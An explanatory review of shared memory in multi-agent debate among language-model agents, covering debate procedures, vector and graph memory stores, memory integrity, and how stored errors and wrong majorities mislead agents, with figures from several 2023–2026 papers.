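# Shared memory in multi-agent debate among language-model agents: how it works and why it needs integrity guarantees

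## Debate among language-model agents and what a shared memory adds

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. When the prompt is a question, the continuation is an answer. The model retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so each prompt must include everything the model should use. An agent is a language model that runs with its own prompt and context and can read and write messages. Two agents may well be the same model, started twice with different instructions.

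In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The aim is to catch mistakes that a single agent would miss. Research on the idea grew quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although its search ended in July 2025.

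Some systems add a shared memory, which is a store that all the agents can read and that their contributions can change. Each entry may be a fact, a piece of reasoning or a link between two things. Agents can then build on earlier work instead of repeating it, but they can also build on earlier mistakes. Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, warn that a single corrupted entry can contaminate all the later reasoning that draws on the memory, and that debate alone does not filter such entries out.

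### The debate procedure

Most later work starts from the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). The procedure requires only sending prompts to the model, not access to its internals.

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The system pastes the other agents' answers, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt.
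3. Each agent writes a new answer in the light of what it has read. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as many rounds as the designer allows.
4. The system settles on one final answer.

A debate round is one cycle in which every agent reads the earlier contributions and gives a new answer. The opening answers, given before there is anything to read, usually count as round one. Debates commonly use three agents and two rounds, according to Meiklejohn's (2026) blog survey of the field, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*.

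Debate designs differ most in how they settle on a final answer. Du and colleagues let the agents continue until their answers converge. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat as typical a version that ends with a majority vote over the final round's answers. In other designs, a judge decides. Among the 97 approaches for which Motger and colleagues could identify a formal decision rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required consensus.

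A probability puzzle shows how the procedure works. Legolas flips a fair coin 2,008 times, and Gimli flips another fair coin 2,009 times. How likely is Gimli to get more heads? The puzzle and the two rival answers below come from an illustration in *MeMAD* (Ling, Liao and colleagues, 2025), but the course of the debate is invented.

In round one, agents A and C each approximate the difference between the two head counts with a bell curve centred on one half, take the area above zero, and answer 0.5063. Agent B argues from symmetry. Gimli has one more flip than Legolas, so he must get either more heads or more tails than Legolas, but not both. With a fair coin the two cases are equally likely, so the answer is exactly 0.5. A vote at this point would choose the wrong answer, 0.5063, by two to one.

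In round two, each agent reads the other two agents' answers. A finds no gap in B's argument and then notices its own mistake. Heads come in whole numbers, so the cutoff on the bell curve belongs at one half, and the area above that is 0.5. A changes its answer to 0.5, B keeps 0.5 and C keeps 0.5063, so the vote is now two to one for the right answer. But B was outnumbered and might have given in instead. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure as a systematic weakness of debate.

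The example makes the benefit of agents reading each other's answers look clearer than it is. A method called self-consistency needs less computation. It samples several answers independently from one model and picks the most common. Ling and colleagues compared it with debate using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on four sets of hard questions. On average, the model alone got 48.6% right, self-consistency 51.2% and debate 52.2%. On these figures, most of debate's gain over the model alone came from generating more than one answer.

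### Debaters, critics and judges

The agents in the coin example were all debaters, which argue for an answer and react to the others. A critic is instructed to attack another agent's output, whether or not it would otherwise object. A judge reads the debate and decides the outcome. Of the 151 approaches in the survey by Motger and colleagues, 38.4% had a judge.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the exchange and could end it early. They wanted to address what they called degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect on it, even if the answer is wrong. They also found that the judge may not be fair when the agents run on different models. Meiklejohn describes the bias as a preference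 for output resembling that of the judge's own model family.

In 81.5% of the surveyed approaches, all the agents in a debate shared one base model, while 27.8% mixed models (some papers tried both). When the agents share a model, the debater, critic and judge differ only in their instructions. Instructions change what the model looks for but not what it learned in training, so a factual error made by one agent is likely to turn up in the others. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. This matters more in systems with a shared memory, where one agent (the contributor) proposes an entry and the rest (the auditors) supply the evidence for or against it.

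### Three things called memory

Tian and colleagues use "memories" to mean the answers from the previous round, and every debate has memory in this sense. These memories exist only in the prompt. The system pastes the answers in, the agents read them, and the next round's answers replace them.

In *HEDGE*, Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) use "shared memory" to mean a store that is separate from the prompts and lasts for one debate. Their system breaks each agent's answer into single claims, keeps the ones likely to be useful, and records which claims support or refute which. An agent receives only a selection of stored entries relevant to its current query, and selecting entries and placing them in a prompt is called retrieval.

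A third kind of memory persists after the debate ends. Ling and colleagues save reasoning from both successful and failed debates, along with the agents' comments on what went right or wrong. When a new question arrives, their system retrieves the most similar cases. Jin and colleagues do something similar. In both systems each agent has its own memory bank, so neither memory is strictly shared. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *G-Memory*, a lasting memory for a whole team of agents that is updated with the record of each task after the team finishes it.

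The longer a memory lasts, the more debates an error in it can affect. A wrong answer pasted into a prompt is gone by the end of the debate, but a wrong entry in a lasting store can turn up months later in a debate on another question.

Motger and colleagues classed only 2.7% of approaches as having long-term memory. Another 94.7% had short-term memory, meaning that agents saw only material from the current debate. Their search predates most of the systems described here, and research on protecting long-term memory is newer still.

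### Why long tasks call for a store

A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once, and a debate fills it quickly. If six agents debate for ten rounds and each prompt carries the full history, every prompt in the last round contains 54 earlier answers, and the prompts for the whole debate contain 1,620, counting repeats. Providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so users pay for all of this text. Passing on only the latest round cuts the total to 324, but an argument from round three that no agent repeats in round four is then missing from later prompts.

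Sun, Zhao and colleagues report in *CortexDebate* that overlong prompts also cause agents to lose track of the input and perform worse. Abaskohi and colleagues add that agents bring back claims the group has already rejected, because the rejection is hard to find in the transcript. In their example, agents without a memory store need four rounds because they return to a rejected guess about who founded something, but they need only three when the reasons for rejecting it are stored.

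The last argument for shared memory is that agents can reuse earlier debates. Ordinary debate systems discard the transcript once they have an answer, which Ling and colleagues consider wasteful when similar problems recur in slightly different form. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) likewise links the need for shared memory to debates growing longer and running over several sessions.

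Shared records help outside debate too. Meiklejohn summarises a 2025 study by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips under many constraints and wrote what they had learned in a shared notebook. The notebook reduced errors from made-up details by 18%. With both the notebook and an extra agent that steered the conversation, 25% of the plans were acceptable, compared with 7.5% for a single agent.

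### Measures, tests and the gains so far

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. F1 gives partial credit for free-text answers. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the given answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the given answer. Attack success rate is the share of attacked items on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Interpreting this rate requires knowing which items were counted, because some researchers include every attacked question and others include only those the system answered correctly before the attack.

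| Test | What the system has to do | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions by combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article | Accuracy or F1 |
| LoCoMo | Answer questions about very long conversations spread over many sessions | F1 |
| ALFWorld | Carry out household tasks in a simulated home, step by step | Success rate |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request in a simulated online shop | Reward, according to how well the purchase fits |
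| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | Accuracy |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions to which many people believe a false answer | Accuracy, or share of true answers |
| MedMCQA | Answer multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams | Accuracy |

Meng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of debate with and without a store. They ran six copies of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in three debate frameworks, on the first four tests in the table, with no memory or with one of four stores. The stores' only protection was a prompt asking the agents to use them safely, yet the average score rose in all 48 combinations of framework, store and test. The gains varied widely. In the MacNet framework, the MemoryBank store added 0.7 points on WebShop, while the G-Memory store added 27.8 on LoCoMo, where the whole task is to remember distant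 sessions. Many of the smaller gains are well within the spread between repeated runs.

Abaskohi and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini on seven benchmarks, report accuracy 5.0 points higher on average than the best competing multi-agent system, with 48% less memory and 34% fewer rounds. Ling and colleagues' lasting memory banks brought average accuracy to 57.2%, five points above the same debate without them. But their agents wrote the stored comments while seeing the correct answers to a set of training questions. Jin and colleagues also used the benchmarks' own labels to mark past debates as right or wrong, though they note that a checking model or the result of running code could replace the labels. A memory filled using an answer key starts out much more reliable than one that agents fill with their own unchecked beliefs.

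### Four meanings of integrity

In computer security, integrity means protection from improper change. Writing on agent memory stretches the word over four properties of an entry:

- It is unaltered and correctly attributed: the stored text is what its writer wrote, under that writer's name.
- Its writer had permission to write it.
- It agrees with the rest of the memory.
- It is true.

Meng and colleagues refer to memory integrity throughout. Their formal model scores a proposed update by its consistency with what the memory already holds, while their experiments measure how well the agents then do on the tests. Consistency and good test performance often go together, but this isn't guaranteed.

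An example from the same paper shows how an entry can have the first three properties on the list and still be false. An agent announces with great confidence that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*, a second agent agrees, and a third, which thinks it was Steven Spielberg, decides not to object. Suppose that the system stores the claim word for word under the first agent's name, that this agent was authorized to contribute, and that the memory already holds two other entries, one saying that *E.T.* came out in 1982 and the other that Hooper directed *Poltergeist*, released the same year. Nothing in the memory contradicts the new entry, and the two older entries even make it somewhat plausible, although Spielberg directed the film.

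Suppose the third agent does propose the correct name in a later debate. The proposal conflicts with an established entry in the shared memory, so a consistency check would count against it. A log of authorship could show which agent introduced the error, and an access rule could keep unauthorized agents from adding more errors, but neither would show which name is correct. The system needs a source outside the shared memory to determine that, such as the film's credits.

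## How entries are proposed, stored and read back

Suppose the correct fact, that Steven Spielberg directed *E.T.*, gets into the memory. It starts as a sentence in one agent's message and may appear in another agent's answer weeks later. In between, the system has to extract it from the message, decide whether to keep it, store it and find it again.

### One fact through the cycle

In this invented example, four agents, A to D, debate a question about films of the 1980s. The notation comes from Meng and colleagues.

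1. **Proposal.** In round t, agent A writes that Spielberg directed *E.T.* The system turns the sentence into a proposed update, Δₜ. The memory at this point is Mₜ.
2. **Audit.** Agents B, C and D each look at the update and at Mₜ, then vote 1 to approve or 0 to reject. B and C approve, and D rejects.
3. **Commit.** A commit rule turns the votes into a decision. Under a simple majority, two approvals out of three are enough.
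4. **Merge.** The system adds the update to the memory: Mₜ₊₁ = Merge(Mₜ, Δₜ). If the vote had failed, Mₜ₊₁ would equal Mₜ.
5. **Retrieval.** In a later debate, a user asks in which city the director of *E.T.* was born. The system retrieves the entries that match the question.

Merging works differently in each design. In a plain list it may just append a line, while in other stores it rewrites or deletes older entries.

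The audit also varies, because a system can gather evidence from the auditors without asking for their opinion. Agents already search the memory during a debate, so Meng and colleagues take one search from each auditor and calculate how much the proposed update would change that search's results.

### Contributors and auditors

Agent A was the contributor in this round, and the other three agents were auditors. Agents hold these roles for one round, in addition to their debating roles. If D is a critic and raises a new fact while attacking A's answer in the next round, D becomes the contributor and A becomes one of the auditors who check D's entry.

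Many working systems have no such audit. AriGraph, G-Memory and RedDebate, described below from their own papers, all store entries without a vote by the agents. The scheme of contributor, auditors and commit rule shows where a check could go, but these systems mostly have none there.

### Vector memory

A vector memory stores each entry with a list of numbers called its embedding. A separate, usually small model produces the embedding from the text and is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. To search the memory, the system embeds the question in the same way and measures how close the question's embedding is to that of every stored entry.

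The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists q and e, it equals (q · e) / (|q| |e|), where q · e is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |q| is the length of q as an arrow. A value of 1 means the two arrows point in the same direction. The system then returns the k entries with the highest values, a method called top-k retrieval.

Meng and colleagues used embeddings of 384 numbers and set k to 5. To keep the calculation short, this example uses invented embeddings of two numbers, each a vector of length 1. The question "In which city was the director of *E.T.* born?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

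| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Spielberg directed *E.T.* | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| *E.T.* came out in 1982 | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| Steven Spielberg was born in Cincinnati | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

If k is 2, the agents receive the director and the release year. The answer to the question is in the third entry, which the system leaves behind because the question doesn't mention Spielberg. Raising k to 3 would help here, but a memory with thousands of entries will contain many other sentences about *E.T.*

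A false entry, "Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*", with the embedding (0.96, 0.28), would have a similarity of 0.94. It would take second place, so the agents would see two rival directors. This happens because similarity measures what an entry is about, and a false statement about a film's director has the same topic as a true one.

Vector memory is convenient because it accepts any text. A single entry can hold a whole argument, including its doubts and conditions, and a search can find it even if the question uses different words. However, vector memory keeps no record of how entries relate to each other. In *AriGraph*, Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024) consider this the main weakness of vector memory, because related facts may be scattered across the memory and a similarity search cannot get from one to the next.

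### Graph memory

A graph memory breaks statements into links, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The same three facts become:

- (*E.T.*, directed by, Steven Spielberg)
- (*E.T.*, released in, 1982)
- (Steven Spielberg, born in, Cincinnati)

Two of the links share the subject *E.T.*, and Spielberg is the object of one link and the subject of another. To answer the question about the city, the system starts at *E.T.*, follows "directed by" to Spielberg and then "born in" to Cincinnati. This two-link path works even though no single entry mentions both the film and the city. Contradictions are also easier to find, because conflicting "directed by" links would both start at *E.T.*

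A link has only three slots, so unless the designer adds more, it has no room for a qualifier such as "probably" or for the argument that led an agent to its conclusion. Inconsistent names also cause problems. If one agent writes *E.T.* and another writes *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial*, the system may create two separate nodes, and a path that starts at one will miss everything attached to the other.

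The difference between the two kinds of memory is clearest on multi-step questions. Anokhin and colleagues tested their graph memory with GPT-4 on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, a similar but harder set, and report F1 scores of 74.7 and 57.0. A vector search that fetched the three closest pieces of text scored 58.1 and 32.1, but they took the vector search scores from an earlier paper by another group.

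Meng and colleagues found a similar gap on the long conversations of LoCoMo. Without any special protection, their two vector stores reached F1 scores between 20.7 and 26.3 across the three debate frameworks, hardly better than no memory, while their two graph stores reached 35.4 to 47.6. Longer debates widened the gap. In the MacNet framework, the score with the vector store MemoryBank rose from 12.4 after one round to 19.8 after three, but only to 20.7 after five. With the graph store G-Memory, the score rose from 28.3 to 38.5 to 47.6 over the same rounds. Meng and colleagues suggest that later entries in the vector store add little because they increasingly overlap with earlier ones.

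The stores also differ in other ways, so the graph structure may not account for all of the improvement. Both graph stores also use embeddings to find a starting point.

### Stores first built for one agent

Three of the four stores that Meng and colleagues put into debates began as the memory of a single agent. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, keeps a library of skills it has learned. MemoryBank comes from chatbots and holds pieces of past conversations. Following a model of human forgetting, it strengthens some entries and discards others according to their age and importance, neither of which depends on whether an entry is true.

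Zhang and colleagues had to adapt these two memories to test them in teams, so they let each agent search the history using the part of the dialogue it could see. This changes who reads the memory, but it adds nothing that only a team would need, such as a rule for handling disagreements between agents about an entry.

AriGraph is the third, and it shows what a careful single-agent design looks like. Anokhin and colleagues built it for an agent that explores text-based games, where it reads descriptions of rooms and objects and chooses what to do. Each description goes through the following steps:

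1. The system stores the full text of the description, which the paper calls an episode.
2. A language model extracts links from the text, such as (key, is in, drawer).
3. The system looks up the existing links for the same objects, and a language model marks those that the new description has made out of date. The system deletes them.
4. The system adds the new links and connects each of them to the episode it came from.

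A search embeds the query and finds the closest links. It then uses the objects at the ends of those links as new queries and repeats this to a set depth. The embeddings also help when related concepts are stored under different names. In the paper's example, a search for "grill" can find (bbq, used for, grilling), although "grill" and "grilling" are separate nodes.

After the search finds links, the system also picks out the episodes they came from. If an episode produced N links and the search found n of them, its score is (n / N) × log₂ N. An episode with four links, two of which were found, scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. An episode that produced only one link always scores zero, since log₂ 1 = 0. The designers intended this because the original text of such an episode adds little to the link. However, the search will not return the source of an isolated claim to someone who wants to check where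 it came from.

In a treasure hunt through twelve rooms, the agent with AriGraph memory finished, while agents that kept their full history, a running summary or a plain vector memory all failed. The AriGraph agent also finished a version with 36 rooms. All the agents had the same planning and decision modules, so the difference in results came from the memory. The scores are averages of the best three of five attempts, which raises every method's score somewhat.

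### G-Memory and its three levels

Zhang and colleagues designed G-Memory for teams from the start. Their complaint about earlier team memories was that these kept only the final product of a task, such as a finished solution, and threw away the exchange that had led to it. G-Memory keeps material at three levels, each of them a graph:

- The interaction level holds the messages from each past task. Every message is a node with its author and text, and links show which message prompted which.
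- The task level has one node for each past task, marked as resolved or failed, with links between related tasks.
- The insight level holds short general lessons, each attached to the tasks that support it.

When a new task arrives, the system embeds it, finds the one or two most similar past tasks, and adds their direct neighbours in the graph. It then retrieves every lesson that any of these tasks supports, along with the old messages. A language model rates how useful each past task is and, for the best few, picks out the steps that mattered. Finally, a language model rewrites the retrieved material for each agent's role, so two agents in the same team may read different versions of the same memory.

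In one of the paper's examples, from the ALFWorld household tasks, a team has to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The system finds an earlier task, putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent tried to put the egg in before washing it and another intervened. The new team gets this exchange as a warning.

After the task ends, the system stores the messages, adds a task node with its result and prompts a language model to draw a lesson. The result comes from the environment, such as a simulated home where software can check whether the cloth is on the countertop. A debate about an open question ends with an answer that most agents agree on, but the debate itself provides no way to check whether that answer is right.

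### What memory adds when nobody attacks it

Zhang and colleagues tried G-Memory with three models, three team frameworks and five tests, and it raised the score in all 45 combinations. Averaged over the five tests, the gain ranged from 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and framework. In DyLAN, the framework closest to ordinary debate, three agents debate and a fourth ranks them. The average gain with DyLAN was between 6.7 and 7.8 points.

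The paper's abstract gives higher figures, "up to 20.89% and 10.12%". These are percentage-point gains over having no memory, each from the single best case of its kind. Scores rose from 58.21% to 79.10% on ALFWorld and from 24.49% to 34.61% on HotpotQA. In that HotpotQA case, a simpler store taken from a simulation of human behaviour reached 33.21%, so the three-level design beat its nearest rival by 1.4 points.

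Other stores did much worse. MemoryBank lowered the score in 25 of the 45 combinations, with no attacker involved, and a memory that kept only past solutions lowered the average in seven of the nine pairings of model and framework. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of help tailored to each agent's role. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every store helped on every test. Those experiments are weaker independent support for G-Memory than they seem, because their unprotected HotpotQA scores for Voyager, MemoryBank and G-Memory match those of Zhang and colleagues to within 0.1 in all nine cases, even though the two groups report using different models.

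Memory may also make answers safer. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), three small language models debate requests from HarmBench, a collection of prompts that ask for harmful material. The debaters share two memories. The short-term memory holds answers from earlier rounds, and the system empties it after each debate. The long-term memory holds lessons, and the debaters can't write to it. After three rounds, a separate model, LlamaGuard, labels every response as safe or unsafe. If any response is unsafe, another model reads the whole debate and writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the system stores as a lesson. In later debates, the system retrieves the five lessons closest to the new prompt by cosine similarity.

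According to the abstract, debate alone reduces unsafe behaviour by 17.7%, and adding long-term memory brings the reduction to more than 23.5%. Both figures are percentage-point drops in the share of all responses, from every debater in every round, that LlamaGuard labelled unsafe.

| Set-up | Unsafe responses on HarmBench | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Each model answers alone, once | 38.7% | |
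| Debate among equals | 28.8% | 9.9 |
| Debate with an added agent that asks probing questions | 21.0% | 17.7 |
| The same, with lessons stored as text | 15.2% | 23.5 |
| The same, with lessons trained into the models | 14.1% | 24.6 |
| The same, with both kinds of lesson | 6.1% | 32.6 |
| The same, with lessons turned into a filter on requests | 3.6% | 35.1 |
| No debate: each model revises its own answer by a fixed rule | 15.4% | 23.3 |

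The text memory therefore accounts for 5.8 of the 23.5 points. In the last row, a model that only revised its own answer did about as well as a debate with text memory. On CoSafe, a second set of prompts written as conversations, the debate did better, with 3.1% unsafe responses against 8.1% for self-revision.

The effect of the text memory varies. In a side experiment on the number of rounds, whose starting figures match those of the debate among equals, the memory cut unsafe responses from 28.9% to 11.7%. With four rounds the rate was 18.0%, so much of the variation may be noise.

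The two best results depend on a filter and on training lessons into a model, rather than on agents reading a store. The filter rejects a request before any debater sees it. Training changes the model's weights, which contain no entry that a person could look up and correct. However, Asad and colleagues keep the text of the lessons and retrain on the full set after every ten new ones, so in principle they could remove a bad lesson and train again.

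LlamaGuard's labels both trigger the lessons and determine the final score. Asad and colleagues found that these labels matched human judgements on 87% of 315 responses. If LlamaGuard consistently misses some kind of harm, no lesson about that harm enters the memory, and the harm doesn't lower the score. The lessons also come from debates on the same benchmark, so a stored lesson is more likely to fit the next prompt. On ordinary trivia questions, the debaters stayed about as accurate as before and seldom refused to answer, so the memory hadn't simply made them refuse everything.

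### Where errors enter

All of these gains came without an attacker, but honest agents still make mistakes, and the system that stores their statements also introduces errors. A true statement can become false or misleading at any of four steps.

**Extraction** turns a message into an entry, but it can lose the speaker's doubt. In Meng and colleagues' example, the confident claim for Hooper and the hesitant one for Spielberg would look equally certain as links. The extracting model may also mix up subject and object or miss a "not". Anokhin and colleagues found it extremely difficult to measure how accurate their graphs were, because the same facts can be represented in many equally good ways.

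**Summarising** turns many messages into a short lesson. G-Memory prompts the model to compare a failed attempt with a successful one and not to speculate, but no later step checks whether the lesson follows from the two attempts. A lesson tends to be more general than the events behind it. Suppose a team gave a wrong answer because it confused two people with similar names. "Check the full name" would be a sound lesson, but "prefer the better-known person" would fix that one case and cause errors in others.

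**Merging** combines the new entry with the old ones. AriGraph deletes links that a new description has made out of date. This works for a single agent in a game, where a key that was in the drawer may now be on the table. In a debate, however, a new claim that conflicts with an old one is usually a disagreement about a fact that hasn't changed. If the memory records that Spielberg directed *E.T.* and an agent then names Hooper, the same procedure could delete the correct link as out of date. In a shared memory, the last contributor could therefore remove anyone else's entries. Two agents that write at the same moment can cause further damage.

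**Retrieval** can mislead agents even when every entry is true, if it fetches irrelevant ones. Fetching more entries can also lower performance. On a set of strategy games, G-Memory scored 55.24% when it added only the direct neighbours of the most similar tasks, and 49.79% when it went one link further. On ALFWorld, starting from five similar tasks instead of one or two lowered the score by as much as 7.71 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material. Some systems give each entry a trust weight so that doubtful ones rank lower. Others avoid having to select entries by giving agents the full transcript.

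The way G-Memory records the use of lessons also makes retrieval errors persist. After each task, whether the team succeeded or failed, the system adds that task to the supporting tasks of every lesson the team received. Because the system finds lessons through their supporting tasks, each use makes a lesson easier to retrieve, including a bad lesson that contributed to a failure.

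## How a wrong entry misleads honest agents

A stored error does harm when an agent reads it and gives a worse answer than it would have given without it. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from debates without a lasting store, where the error was another agent's answer from the previous round or a false passage that researchers had put in the prompt. This evidence is still relevant to shared memory, because a retrieved entry also reaches an agent as text in its prompt. The agents in these studies were honest, while deliberate poisoning adds an attacker who can choose the text.

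### A vote compared with a second round

In Tian and colleagues' model, an agent that sees only the question answers correctly with probability p. An agent that has also read the previous round's answers, N of them wrong, answers correctly with probability exp(−αN). The constant α measures how easily wrong answers mislead the agent, so a larger α makes accuracy fall faster as N grows.

With three agents and p = 0.6, all three are right in round one in 0.6³ = 21.6% of debates. The first two columns of the table give the other cases. In round two, each agent is right with probability q, so the majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. For example, with one wrong answer and α = 0.5, q is exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and the majority is right in 65.7% of such debates.

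| Wrong answers in round one | Share of debates | Majority right after round two, α = 0.5 | Majority right after round two, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 65.7% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 30.6% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 12.7% | 57.3% |
| All debates | 100% | 59.6% | 86.2% |

A vote right after round one gives the right answer in the first two rows, which make up 64.8% of debates. A second round lowers this share to 59.6% if α is 0.5 and raises it to 86.2% if α is 0.2. It makes no difference to the share if α is about 0.43.

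The example contradicts the conclusion Tian and colleagues draw from their formula, that voting sets a ceiling on what debate can achieve. Their argument compares bounds on the two probabilities, not the probabilities themselves, and a lower guaranteed minimum for debate doesn't mean that debate does worse. Debate's extra computation doesn't explain the difference between debate and voting in the example. Two rounds with three agents produce six answers, and a vote among six independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time if a coin toss settled ties.

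The formula wrongly makes an agent certain to be right whenever it has read no wrong answers. This barely affects the example. If three right answers gave each agent a 0.6 chance of being right, the result for α = 0.2 would still be 78.6%. The error matters more over many rounds, because three right answers can never change, while every other combination has some chance of becoming three right answers. The formula therefore implies that any debate will end correctly if it goes on long enough, but extra rounds sometimes lowered accuracy in Tian and colleagues' own tests.

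After round one, the formula also leaves out the difficulty of the question. If p is 0.1 and α is 0.2, it predicts that an agent is right 10% of the time alone and 55% of the time after reading three wrong answers.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) measured how often debate turns a right opening majority wrong, which they call a collapse, and a wrong one right, which they call a correction. They had three copies of one model debate questions from MMLU-Pro. In 6,525 debates among openly available models, they counted 251 collapses and 804 corrections, so accuracy was 8.48 percentage points higher after debate than at the first vote. This comparison somewhat favours debate, because the agents answered for three more rounds, and a vote among the same total number of independent answers might also have beaten the first vote.

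Correct majorities collapse more often in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-8B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.46% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.15%. Collapses also occurred in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Li and colleagues also looked for a way to stop only the risky debates. They measured beforehand how readily each model changed its answer under pressure, and tuned a stopping rule on the other models for the best net result. The rule never stopped a debate, because every threshold that would have stopped any did more harm than good. A different rule restored the first majority whenever it changed in the next round. On a separate set of debates with many collapses, this rule prevented 74 collapses but also undid 56 corrections.

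### Masking earlier answers

Since wrong answers in the prompt do the damage, Tian and colleagues propose removing them. Their method adds a step between two rounds:

1. An agent reads all the answers from the previous round and marks each one "yes", "no" or "not sure".
2. The system drops the answers marked "no". Depending on how strict the designer wants to be, it keeps or drops the "not sure" ones.
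3. The agents write their next answers with only the remaining ones in their prompts.

A second version replaces the agent's judgement with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, token by token. The system keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, on the assumption that a model is less confident when it makes mistakes. This version shortens the prompts and uses about 30% fewer tokens than plain debate, while the self-judging version uses 13% to 41% more.

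Tian and colleagues tested both versions with three agents and two rounds. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in mathematics:

| Model | Vote among six answers | Plain debate | Masking by own judgement | Masking by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
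| QwQ-32B | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

Most differences between debate with and without masking are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Voting beats plain debate with three of the four models but loses by 8.2 points with the fourth, which again shows that debate can outperform voting.

The largest gain from masking came on MATH, a harder set of problems, where perplexity masking raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 9.0 points, to 80.2%. The same model scored 77.8% when it answered once on its own and 82.0% with a vote among six answers, so most of the gain made up for accuracy lost in the debate.

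Masking can also remove right answers. The perplexity version always discards two answers out of three, even if all three are right, and it can keep a confident mistake. With QwQ-32B, it lowered accuracy on MATH from 79.2% to 75.0%. Jin and colleagues later tested masking on four benchmarks with three small models, and average accuracy fell below that of plain debate for all three models. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, where Gemma-3-4B fell from 69.2% to 44.8%. They suggest that masking discarded useful information, though they were promoting a rival method.

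The agents often fail to recognise the wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the answers itself, it caught all the wrong ones in 71.4% of cases on GSM8K, 39.6% on MATH and only 6.6% on MMLU-Pro. Hu gives a general reason for this in *One Axis, No Brake*. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful changes would therefore need a way to tell whether the original answer was right, and an agent with that ability would have little need for the filter.

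### When most of the agents share the mistake

Tian and colleagues' formula treats the opening answers as independent, but agents that share a base model tend to make the same mistakes. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, call this a shared misconception. They say a model has a misconception if, by the model's estimate, a wrong idea explains most questions of a certain kind better than the right idea does. The misconception is shared when several agents have it. Estornell and Liu prove, within their mathematical framework, that a debate's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

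Their framework attributes an agent's next answer to two influences. The first is its prior belief, the plausibility it assigns to each idea given the question and its training. The second is its peers' answers, which multiply that plausibility by how well the idea accounts for every answer in the prompt.

Suppose that there are only two ideas, one right and one wrong, and that an agent starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the right one. Each answer it reads doubles the odds of the idea that answer supports. If the prompt contains the agent's own right answer and two wrong ones from its peers, the new odds are 3 × 2 / (2 × 2) = 1.5 to 1, so the probability that the agent answers correctly falls from 75% to 60%. If the agent initially favours the wrong idea, with odds of 1 to 3 for the right one, the same three answers change those odds to 1 to 6, a 14% probability of answering correctly.

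Multiplying in this way treats each answer as independent evidence, even when copies of one model are repeating the same error. As similar answers accumulate, the other answers and even the question stop affecting the result. The same shared errors can also get past automatic checks on a proposed entry.

A shared memory would make the double counting worse. Suppose all three agents retrieve a false entry, and it lowers each agent's own odds of being right from 3:1 to 1:1. The entry affects each agent directly and also makes its two peers more likely to answer wrongly. If both peers do, the agent's odds fall to 1 × 2 / (2 × 2), or 1:2. The entry and the two peers' answers look like three pieces of evidence for the wrong answer, but they come from a single source.

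Estornell and Liu directly tested how a majority influences a model's answer. They picked a target answer at random, regardless of whether it was correct, and showed the model eleven responses, some giving the target and the rest giving another answer. The more responses gave the target, the more likely the model was to repeat it. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, all now old.

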